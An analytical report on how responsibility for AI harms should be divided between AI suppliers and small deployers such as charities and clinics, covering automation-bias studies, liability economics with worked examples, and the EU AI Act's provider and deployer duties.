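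An organisation may fail to notice that an AI system is bad even when it sees the results. In one of the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 118 doctors decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. They learned at once whether each patient recovered. The labels were meaningless and the drug had no effect, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

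As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, some deference to the AI system was reasonable, because the disease was invented and the doctors could not know whether anyone had validated the system. The ratings are harder to excuse, because the doctors had seen every recovery themselves.

Other studies are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected 13 studies that looked for automation bias. Nine found it, but the evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers, who had little reason to check anything. That is a fair criticism of the CV and tissue-sample experiments, but it doesn't explain the results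 with doctors. The encouraging findings apply better to a caseworker reading a letter about a familiar client than to a volunteer monitoring a benefits chatbot.

AI systems now make fewer mistakes than those in these experiments, which may make reviewers less alert. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that oversight weakens as AI improves, because reviewers do less of the work themselves and become less skilled at it. This is plausible, but clients could still be safer overall. If a system's error rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent while the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from half to a fifth, the errors reaching clients would drop from 50 to 8 per thousand. But those eight would be harder to catch, and a duty to appoint a reviewer would do little to stop them.

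### Whether oversight duties only move the blame

Some critics think oversight rules mainly provide somebody to blame. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2022 Ben Green argued that oversight policies fail to fix flawed government algorithms, while making them look legitimate and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises both arguments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Fink reads the EU AI Act in a similar way. Fink warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures that no overseer could realistically prevent, and that heavier reliance on human oversight may come with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

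This could happen in a small clinic. Suppose a receptionist approves a list of appointments sorted by an AI system, and the system has put a patient with chest pain at the bottom. The receptionist's initials are on the list, but nothing at the clinic shows that the supplier released an untested update last week. The experiments strengthen the criticism because they show that reviewers fail often enough for suppliers to expect it. A supplier who knows that doctors miss two thirds of faulty drafts can't justify doing less testing by saying that a human checks everything.

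Defenders of oversight reply that the reviewer knows things about the individual case that no supplier knows. There is good evidence for this in medicine. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices and found that AI drafts often missed the clinical context. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, nearly all AI-drafted replies in pilots at working clinics needed editing before they were sent. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. That is far better than the doctors did with drafted replies, perhaps because clinicians checking a dictated note already know what it should contain.

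So reviewers are worth having, at least when they know the client. The critics' objection is strongest against a rule that lets the reviewer replace testing by the supplier. The receptionist is an extra safeguard as long as the supplier keeps its own duties. Otherwise, the clinic has made the receptionist responsible for an update that nobody there knew about.

### Errors a non-specialist can and cannot catch

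Staff without technical training can catch errors that conflict with something they already know. They can spot the wrong name, a breezy tone in a letter to a bereaved parent, or a referral that sends a man to a women's refuge. Knowing the local services is more useful here than knowing how AI works, because a referral to an advice centre that closed last year looks fine to anyone who doesn't know it has closed. Plausible factual errors, such as an out-of-date income limit for a benefit, are harder to catch. Staff can find them by looking up the figure, but they have little reason to check when the letter reads well.

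Staff without training cannot reliably catch systematic bias or a slow decline in accuracy. Gaube and colleagues assign both tasks to people who monitor combined data over days or weeks, such as the system's developers.

Suppose a caseworker checks 20 suggested referrals a week and the system's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, raising the average from one error a week to two. Even a caseworker who caught every error would still see at most one in about 39 per cent of weeks, which was normal before the decline. A caseworker who caught a third of them, as the doctors did with drafted replies, would go from noticing about one error every three weeks to about two, and could easily put that down to chance. A supplier that collected corrections from 100 such caseworkers would see the weekly total rise from about 33 to 67.

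## Arguments for placing duties on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply

A supplier that pools its customers' corrections can prevent some harms far more cheaply than any of those customers could alone. Many economists and lawyers think such cost differences should largely decide who is responsible.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that could have prevented a loss at the lowest cost. Making that party pay for the loss gives it a reason to prevent the next one, and nobody wastes money on more expensive precautions. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a rule for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). A court would ask which party was in the better position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party would pay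 even if it had not been careless.

Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A court applying this test has to compare the two amounts itself. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a test under which the court only has to decide which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on the result. The ability to act matters for small deployers, which often have no means of changing their systems.

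Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, report that in 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission recommended placing losses on the cheapest cost avoiders or on those who can insure most cheaply. Li and colleagues argue that developers can avoid design risks most cheaply because they hold information about their systems that outsiders cannot easily get or understand.

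Often, though, both sides can reduce a risk. According to the economist Steven Shavell, the law should then aim for each party to add precautions until another pound spent would prevent only a pound of expected harm. In theory, either negligence or strict liability can achieve this, provided that under strict liability an injured party who was careless recovers less or nothing.

It is harder to limit how much people do something risky, such as how many clients a charity sends to its chatbot, than to get them to do it carefully. In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell observed that a party that escapes liability by being careful will keep expanding its activity until it gains nothing more. It would be better for society if the party stopped earlier, once the extra benefit no longer outweighed the harm from extra accidents. As Li and colleagues explain, no liability rule can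 solve this for both sides, because someone has to bear the losses that remain even when everyone is careful, and only that party has a reason to cut back.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to companies and organisations that share an AI system. If several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them encourages that party to do too little. The book argues that a human supervisor who approves the last step may currently be liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. A receptionist who initials an appointment list sorted by AI is in a similar position to the supervisor.

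### A worked example with 2,000 charities

In this invented example, a system provider supplies the same chatbot to 2,000 charities. Each year, the chatbot has a 2 per cent chance of causing a £50,000 harm at each charity, so the expected total is 40 harms a year, costing £2 million. The provider could spend £200,000 to test the chatbot and fix enough faults to cut the chance to 0.5 per cent at every charity. The expected total would then be ten harms a year, costing £500,000.

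Each charity could instead pay £3,000 to have the same test done on its own copy. If they all did, they would spend £6 million, three times the loss they were trying to prevent. Each would pay £3,000 to avoid £750 of expected harm, so even a charity that cared about its clients' losses as much as its own would be right not to buy the test.

The charities can still reduce the risk after the provider's test. Suppose each can spend £100 a year to let clients talk to a person instead of the chatbot, and this halves the remaining risk. The expected harm at each charity would then fall from £250 to £125.

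| Precaution | Total yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider tests the system once for everyone | £200,000 | £1,500,000 | £1,300,000 gained |
| Each charity has its own copy tested | £6,000,000 | £1,500,000 | £4,500,000 lost |
| Each charity offers a human alternative after the provider's test | £200,000 | £250,000 | £50,000 gained |

So the provider should do the testing, and the charities should offer the human alternative. A court applying Hand's test would reach the same conclusions, but only if it knew all these figures. It would probably know few of them, which is a good reason to prefer Calabresi's question about who was better placed to find them out.

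Upstream testing is worthwhile only if the provider has enough customers. With fewer than 267 charities, the provider's test would cost more than the harm it prevented. A company that builds a chatbot for a single clinic can't share the cost among customers, and the clinic may be better off with a simpler product. Keeping a person available locally usually costs much more than £100 a year, and in this example it stops being worthwhile above £125. It would be worth paying more where the possible harm was greater, as it was for the people NEDA served.

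### Organisations with too little to lose

Suppose one of these charities has only £10,000. If its chatbot causes a £50,000 harm, the charity can lose at most £10,000, and the injured client goes without the other £40,000. Under strict liability, the human alternative therefore saves the charity only £25 a year (0.25 per cent of £10,000), and the remaining £100 of the benefit goes to clients. A charity that looked only at its own finances would not spend £100 to save £25, so the threat of being sued would not make it provide the human alternative.

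Economists call such a party "judgment proof". Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that parties who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care and may take up risky activities they should avoid. The problem is milder under negligence, because a party that takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, the human alternative would save the charity its whole expected payment under negligence, but that is only £50, which is still too little. The charity would need £20,000 to lose before negligence gave it a reason to act, and £40,000 under strict liability.

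Some charities will spend the £100 anyway because they care about their clients, not because of liability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related problem. A deployer that checks its AI system carefully pays the full cost of checking, but the knowledge and tools it produces also help other deployers. The smaller the share of the damage a deployer has to bear, the less checking it will do, and the charity with £10,000 bears a fifth of the damage.

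Such a charity is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. After the provider's test, full cover would cost £250 a year if the premium exactly matched the risk, but £200 of that would pay for losses the charity could never have covered itself. Shavell made the same point about an injurer with $30,000 facing a $100,000 claim. Seven tenths of the premium would pay for the $70,000 that the injurer could not have covered.

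The law could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this improves care when insurers can see what precautions their customers take. If the insurer in the example halved the premium for charities that offer a human alternative, each charity would save £125 on its premium by spending £100 on the alternative. The insurer could check that the alternative exists by ringing the number. Checking whether a volunteer reads chatbot transcripts attentively would be much harder, so insurance could make the charity less careful about that task.

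Compulsory insurance can also shut out organisations that ought to be allowed to continue. Shavell was concerned about people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks but who cannot afford the premium, perhaps because the benefits are not financial. Many charities fit this description because the value of their work goes to their clients.

A direct duty avoids some of these difficulties. A regulator can require charities that use a chatbot to offer a human alternative before anyone is hurt, and can order those that don't to switch the chatbot off. That order works as well on a charity with £10,000 as on one with £10 million, although somebody has to pay for inspections.

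### How each side reacts to the other

In the worked example, neither the provider nor the charities change their behaviour when the other side does more or less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an AI supply chain in which each side does respond to the other. A developer makes a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it. Each can add some safety, and they share the revenue. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

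A simple example using their equations shows how this happens. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the two companies always split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3. Now suppose the law forbids the specialist from selling anything below 1.8. The developer can stop adding safety, because the specialist then has to supply the whole 1.8. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.8.

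Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both parties did better than no regulation or a standard for only one of them. A small deployer in the specialist's position would be even worse off, because it couldn't add the missing safety and would have to break the rule or give up the system.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find this backfiring effect in a model of one provider and several competing firms. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simplified costs that Laufer and colleagues use. In Tsoy's model, the provider collects *n* examples for safety training and each firm adds *k* of its own. The firm's total level of safety is *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the firm's work. Each firm has a level of safety that suits it best and adds only enough examples to reach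 it.

Small deployers do no safety training of their own, so any extra safety training by the provider makes their products safer. When a firm does train, the provider's extra work can replace the firm's. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's, and a firm that wants a level of 150 adds 50 examples. If the provider instead collects 22,500 examples, which are worth 150, the firm adds none and the product is no safer than before. This would be a serious objection to upstream duties if deployers generally did their own safety training.

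Tsoy also found that the provider may invest too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. The firms would be better off if they all paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately. The 2,000 charities have the same problem. Even if each has only £10,000 to lose, the provider's test would save each one £150 a year. The total saving of £300,000 is more than the test costs, but no single charity has a reason to pay for it.

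*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) adds a person who can check the AI system's output, which neither of these models includes. A decision-maker, such as a doctor, must choose between a safe action and a risky one that might injure somebody else. An AI system recommends one of them. When the system is reliable, its recommendation is right, and otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The decision-maker can pay to check the recommendation, which detects some unreliable recommendations and never flags a reliable one.

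If the decision-maker is liable for harm, he checks exactly when checking is worth the cost, but the developer spends nothing on accuracy because buyers won't pay more for accuracy they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the decision-maker often relies too readily on the system.

Whether it is better to make the decision-maker or the developer liable depends on how reliable the system already is. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their model with a case in which checking exposes 80 per cent of unreliable recommendations. Under their formulas, decision-maker liability gives the better overall result in this case when the system starts out reliable between about 14 and 65 per cent of the time, and developer liability is better above 65 per cent. The inputs are made up, so nobody should apply these thresholds to a real product, but they suggest that the case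 for making developers liable gets stronger as AI systems improve.

The case for making the developer liable is also stronger when people are bad at checking. The primary care doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies caught about a third of the faulty ones. If checkers catch one third of errors instead of 80 per cent, and nothing else changes, developer liability gives a better result at every level of reliability at which anybody would use the system. Most small deployers probably check no better than those doctors did.

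In this model, good checking may lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. If the decision-maker will catch 80 per cent of unreliable recommendations, the developer gains only a fifth of what it otherwise would from improving accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues also considered making the decision-maker liable unless he has checked. This rule leads to too much checking, some of it done only to pass liability on to the developer. In low-risk work, such wasted effort is more likely when people are worse at checking.

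Two of De Chiara and colleagues' assumptions limit what their findings imply for charities. The first is that both parties can pay in full. They acknowledge that otherwise the best rule would change and regulation in advance might be necessary, and they cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that it may be desirable to make a manufacturer pay whatever a product's user cannot. The second is that buyers cannot observe accuracy. If buyers could, making the decision-maker liable would lead both sides to do the right amount to prevent harm. Publishing test results could therefore partly substitute for developer liability, at least for buyers who can understand the results and have enough money at stake to care.

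### Whether a duty can require the impossible

Another argument for placing duties upstream is moral. A principle usually traced to Immanuel Kant holds that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody can have a duty to do something they are unable to do. A clinic with 200 patients cannot determine whether its AI system is biased, so it cannot have a duty to do so.

A clinic that cannot test an AI system can always decline to use it, so its duty is arguably to test the system or do without it. In the same way, someone who cannot drive has a duty to stay off the road. Negligence law applies similar reasoning to people who take on skilled work without the skill.

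This argument is a good reply to a deployer that claims to have no duties at all. A board with no technical skill usually still knows whether anyone on its staff can test software. It can also ask the supplier who tested the system, on whom, and what they found, and refuse to go ahead if the supplier doesn't answer.

But a deployer can't refuse AI it doesn't know about. NEDA says nobody told it about Tessa's generative upgrade, in which case it had no chance to refuse. A deployer's duty to stop using a system that has changed therefore depends on the supplier's duty to announce the change. Refusing is also harder when the AI is built into software the deployer already depends on.

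Refusing a system can also hurt the people the duty is meant to protect. Suppose the chatbot in the worked example is worth £600 a year to each charity's clients. Before the provider's test, it causes £1,000 of expected harm per charity, so the charities should refuse it. After the test, it causes £250, and a charity that refuses it leaves its clients £350 worse off. A rule that organisations must not use any system they cannot test would make the charities refuse it in both cases.

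The reply would also justify unreasonable duties. If a law required every parish to inspect the training data behind its chatbot, defenders of the law could say that any parish unable to do this is free to go without a chatbot. That option makes the duty possible to obey, but it doesn't make it reasonable. Suppliers have a choice too. A company that sells a chatbot to charities knowing that they have no technical staff could have declined to sell it to them or done the testing first.

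"Ought implies can" therefore rules out an unqualified duty on small deployers to run technical tests. They still have duties to ask for evidence, to refuse a system when the evidence is missing and the possible harm is serious, and to stop using it when they learn that something has gone wrong. The choice between having someone upstream test the system and doing without it still has to rest on the costs.

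### Unforeseen uses, careless deployers and higher prices

No one sees the whole AI supply chain. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know the limitations of their models but not how people will use them, while the organisations that use the models know how they use them but not their limitations. Some risks arise only when components from several companies interact, so the companies would miss them even if they exchanged information honestly. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also hold companies further up the chain responsible for the risks they shape.

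The objection is much stronger for some suppliers than for others. A model developer may not know that a congregation is using its model for pastoral advice, but Cass, which ran Tessa, knew it was supplying a chatbot to an eating-disorder charity and could foresee that people would ask about dieting. A company that sells a product for a particular purpose can reasonably be expected to test it for that purpose. A charity that puts a general-purpose chatbot to an unusual use should at least tell the supplier, since only the charity knows about that use.

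The world also changes after a supplier has finished testing. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) note that data go out of date even if they were complete and correct when a developer built the system. They propose dividing liability partly by where the harm came from. If an advice centre closes, the local charity will hear of it before a software company does, and can report it more cheaply than the company could discover it.

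Li and colleagues would hold developers strictly liable only for risks that were predictable given what was known at the time. They argue that liability for unpredictable risks mostly discourages useful work and prevents little harm. Organisations that operate AI systems would be liable only if they were at fault, except where the use was exceptionally dangerous. This suits small deployers fairly well, but it leaves clients to bear the losses from harms that nobody could have predicted.

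Critics also worry that deployers will grow careless if somebody else is responsible. The worked example partly supports this worry. Before the provider's test, the human alternative would save the charity with £10,000 about £100 a year, just enough to cover its cost. After the test, it would save only £25. If the provider also had to pay for all the remaining harm, the charity would save nothing.

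Some of this reduction in care is sensible, because a precaution is worth less once the system is safer. In the example, the human alternative prevents £500 of harm at each charity before the test and £125 afterwards. It costs £100, so it is still worth having, and the remedy is to require charities to provide it while leaving the provider's responsibility unchanged. Making a charity liable for faults it cannot find would do little to improve its care. Holding it responsible for things it can do, such as answering complaints and keeping a person available, would be more useful.

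The most practical objection is about price. Tsoy shows that if a regulator simply moves an existing liability from firms to their provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody invests more in safety. Adding new liability can even reduce that investment. It encourages the provider to prevent the harms it can, but it also lowers everyone's profits, and the second effect is larger if better training would not have prevented most of the harm. Very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

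Tsoy's result about moving liability assumes that firms would have paid for the harm, but the charities in the example would pay for only a fifth of it. Before liability moves, a charity with £10,000 can expect to pay £200 a year for harm, and its clients bear another £800. If the provider becomes liable for everything, it will run the test, spending £200,000 a year on testing and £500,000 on the remaining harm. If it passes these costs on in full, each charity's bill rises by £350. The charity is then £150 worse off and its clients are £800 better off. The higher price covers losses that clients used to bear without compensation, and a test that prevents most of those losses.

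The example leaves out the costs of running a liability system, such as lawyers' fees. Hylton (2013) cites an analysis by Polinsky and Shavell that weighed the costs and benefits of product liability and found the case for it weak for a wide range of products. Goldberg and Zipursky published a reply defending product liability. Such doubts are stronger where buyers can judge a product's safety and avoid dangerous ones, which charities choosing a chatbot mostly can't do.

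Even so, some charities could not afford another £350, and some suppliers would stop serving them. The risk of losing access is greatest with free services such as Tessa, because a company in Cass's position that had to test every upgrade and pay for any harm would probably charge for the chatbot or withdraw it. Where clients would be worse off without the service, a funder or the state may have to pay for the testing, because letting the supplier skip it would save the charity money by putting its clients at risk.

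## How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives separate duties to the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. For a list of sensitive uses, it assigns most of the technical work to the supplier, broadly in line with the cost arguments. Outside that list, both sides have few duties. An organisation can also take on the supplier's duties unintentionally if it uses an AI system for something the supplier ruled out. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these rules and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

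### Providers, deployers and high-risk uses

The Act's "provider" is roughly a system provider. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, an online copy of the amended text, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not users pay for it. The Act does not count people using AI privately as deployers.

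A European charity in NEDA's position would be a deployer, and the company behind its chatbot would have a provider's duties even though the charity paid nothing. But a charity that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name could be the provider from the start, because the Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that have a system developed for them.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as some medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services. For small organisations, the most likely listed uses are recruiting staff and deciding who receives public benefits.

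The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the benefits entry also covers private organisations that do this work on a public authority's behalf. If a council pays a charity to assess claims for housing support, software that ranks the claimants is probably high-risk. If a food bank uses the same software to decide whom to phone about its own parcels, that use is probably outside the high-risk list, although a wrong ranking could leave a family without help in either case.

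A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change the system's purpose. A provider can exempt a listed system if, for example, it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. But DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that this exemption is never available for systems that profile people.

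### Duties in Article 26

Article 26 lists what the deployer of a high-risk system must do. The table below takes the duties from Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, leaving out those that apply only to police, banks or public authorities. The middle column is a judgement about whether an organisation could comply without technical staff.

| Duty | Technical staff needed? | Reason |
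|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Partly | Anyone can follow clear instructions, but some may require settings or checks that ordinary staff do not understand. |
| Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Partly | A caseworker can judge a case without technical training, but may not recognise how the system tends to fail. |
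| Make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, if the deployer controls them | Yes | Staff can see whether data are relevant. Whether they are representative is a statistical question. |
| Monitor the system as the instructions describe | Depends on the instructions | Reporting odd results is easy. Measuring accuracy over time is not. |
| Suspend use and report if there is reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately | No | Staff need contact details and permission to stop. |
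| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them | Partly | Somebody has to know where the logs are and stop the software from deleting them. |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work | No | A letter is enough. |
| Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them | No | A sentence on a form is enough. |
| Cooperate with the authorities | No | The deployer may have to ask the supplier for technical answers. |

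If the supplier stores the logs, the supplier has to keep them and the charity does not. But Article 26 does not entitle the charity to read them, so it could not count on having the kind of transcripts that the researchers used to find faults in Tessa.

The supplier also has considerable influence over how hard the system is to monitor, because it writes the instructions. One supplier might ask customers to email any ranking that looks wrong. Another might tell them to compare error rates between ethnic groups every three months, which a clinic with 200 patients could not usefully do. A small deployer should therefore read the instructions before buying, since they will determine the extent of its legal duty.

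A deployer needs no technical skill to suspend use of a system, but its duty to do so begins only when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. An organisation that cannot detect falling accuracy will seldom have such a reason. A provider must inform customers when it corrects a system that breaks the rules, but Articles 25 and 26 give deployers no general right to advance notice of an upgrade.

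People can also ask for an explanation of certain decisions. According to RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights. A charity could tell a rejected job applicant that it interviewed only the ten people the software ranked highest, but it would need the supplier's help to explain why the software ranked the applicant forty-first.

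The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity to look for bias, but does not require them to. This may be little help to a small clinic, which would have to pool its records with other clinics to learn much, because Article 4a forbids anyone who relies on it from passing the data to other parties.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

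Article 27 requires some deployers, before first using a listed high-risk system, to assess how it may affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or to price life or health insurance. The Act's introductory recitals give health care, social services and housing as examples of public services, so the duty will apply to many clinics and charities. A congregation that only holds worship is unlikely to be covered.

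The deployer must describe how, when and how often it will use the system and who is likely to be affected. It must then identify the specific harms those people could suffer, explain who will oversee the system, and state what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

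Most of the assessment required by Article 27 suits a small organisation quite well. A shelter knows better than a software company who comes to it and whether those people would dare to complain. Identifying the harms is harder because they depend partly on how the system fails, and the article requires deployers to take account of what the provider has told them about the system.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has already done. A provider with 2,000 charities as customers could write a single assessment of the system's known weaknesses, and each charity could add details of its own clients and complaints procedure, but Article 27 does not require the provider to write one. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees much of the Act, must produce a template questionnaire, including an automated tool. The amendments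 also let deployers refer to a data protection impact assessment they have already done instead of repeating it.

A copied assessment could easily be worthless. If the provider tested its system on adults who speak the national language and the shelter mostly houses recent refugees, the shelter has to notice the difference. To do that, it needs to know its clients and read the provider's document, which is more realistic to expect of a shelter than testing the software.

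### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A clinic could do this by adding its logo to a recruitment tool it bought. The clinic can avoid taking on the duties this way by leaving off its logo or by agreeing in its contract with the supplier that the supplier keeps them.

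A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. Small deployers are unlikely to do this to a finished product because they rarely have the access or skill. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that substantial modification is generally not possible with off-the-shelf tools that have a specific function.

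If a deployer changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, the deployer becomes the provider. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an agent, an AI assistant configured for a task, to sift CVs. Such a change may take no skill, since many assistants let a user create an agent by typing a paragraph of instructions.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must normally help the new provider comply, but not if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

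### A charity that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a housing charity with 12 staff and an income of €400,000 receives 80 applications for a caseworker's job. The manager has a subscription to a general AI assistant. She gives it the job description and the CVs, tells it what the charity values, and asks it to rank the applicants.

This is almost certainly a high-risk use, even though the manager intends to make the final choice herself. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft includes tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates, and ranking people on their personal details will usually be profiling. According to DLA Piper, she could probably have used the assistant to arrange interviews or find duplicate applications without making it high-risk, as long as this did not influence who was chosen.

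The provider is harder to identify, because that depends on how the supplier describes the assistant. The European Commission's draft would treat an assistant as high-risk from the start if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The supplier would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the charity only a deployer. A line in the terms of service excluding recruitment would not be enough if the advertisements showed recruiters using the assistant. DLA Piper points out that many companies market general assistants for recruitment and other personnel work.

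The table shows the three likely results. The first is based on a draft that would not be binding even in its final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| How the supplier describes the assistant | Who is the provider | Help the charity can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for general use, without consistently excluding high-risk uses | The supplier | Instructions for using a high-risk system, which the supplier has had to assess |
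| Intended only for limited purposes, such as drafting letters, with nothing said about changing it into a high-risk system | The charity | Technical documents, known failures and access for testing |
| Clearly not to be changed into a high-risk system, in all its materials | The charity | None under Article 25(2) |

If the supplier is the provider, the charity has the duties in Article 26. It must follow the instructions, appoint a competent overseer, tell applicants about the AI and keep any logs it controls. RTR includes recruitment systems among those an employer must announce to staff and their representatives. The charity probably also has to do an impact assessment, because it provides a public service. Twelve people can manage most of this, although the experiment with biased hiring recommendations suggests that the overseer may not protect applicants much.

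If the charity is the provider, it must meet all the obligations in Article 16. Before it uses the assistant to rank anybody, it needs a risk management system, documents explaining how the assistant works, evidence that the assistant is accurate and secure, and a quality management system. It must then assess whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that it does, attach the CE mark (the label used on products that meet EU rules) and register the assistant. It does not have to hire an outside assessor, since among the uses in Annex III only biometric systems currently involve one. Afterwards it must monitor the assistant and correct any faults that breach the Act.

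The charity could do the registration and sign the declaration, but it could not truthfully complete the technical documents by itself, because it does not know how the supplier trained the model or what the tests found. Article 25(2) is meant to solve this by requiring the original supplier to cooperate closely and provide the necessary information, including documents good enough to assess compliance and a description of known limitations and failures. The supplier must also give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. The 2026 amendments specified these forms of help and added fines for withholding them.

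A charity without technical staff would have trouble using that help. Access for testing is of little use if nobody there can design a test. A list of known failures would be much more useful, especially if it included the assistant's tendency to rank applicants with foreign qualifications too low, because the manager could then read those CVs herself.

A supplier owes the charity none of this if it clearly specifies that its assistant is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Suppliers have another reason to exclude high-risk uses, because under the Commission's draft, doing so consistently keeps them from being the provider of a high-risk system. Few suppliers will therefore stay in the middle row of the table, where they owe help to a customer who has changed the assistant's purpose.

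Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply the models, tools or services used in it. The agreement has to specify the information and technical access the provider needs. The article doesn't give ordinary deployers the same right. If a recruitment company builds its product on another company's model, it can insist on such an agreement, but a charity that uses the finished product can't.

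A charity that has become a provider could try to rely on Article 25(4), because the exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use appears only in Article 25(2). The supplier would reply that it never supplied anything for a high-risk system, and that the exception would be pointless if customers could avoid it by using Article 25(4). The supplier's argument seems more likely to succeed.

A charity whose supplier has clearly excluded high-risk uses should therefore not use the assistant to rank applicants. Its staff can read the 80 CVs themselves, or it can buy a product made for recruitment, whose provider must do the technical work. This is reasonable as long as the charity knows about the rule. But the manager could produce a ranking in five minutes without telling anyone, and surveys suggest that many trustees do not know what AI their staff use.

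It is also uncertain how much a deployer has to do before it has changed a system's purpose. Setting up a reusable CV-sifting agent probably qualifies, but pasting in a single batch of CVs may or may not. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and this is one of the more important questions for them to cover.

### Helpline and parish chatbots

A chatbot that answers questions about a charity's services or the times of Mass, or that gives pastoral advice, is not on the Annex III list. Its deployer has no duty under the Act to appoint an overseer, keep logs, assess the effects on users or suspend the service after a harmful answer. Its provider does not have to carry out the assessment required for high-risk systems.

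Some health chatbots will be high-risk by the other route. A chatbot sold to prevent or treat an illness may be a medical device, and a device that needs an outside assessment can be high-risk under the Act. A European version of Tessa might qualify, depending on what its provider said it was for. A general helpline chatbot that began to give diet advice after an upgrade probably would not, although its users could be just as vulnerable.

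The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. When a charity uses another company's chatbot, the supplier is therefore responsible for the notice.

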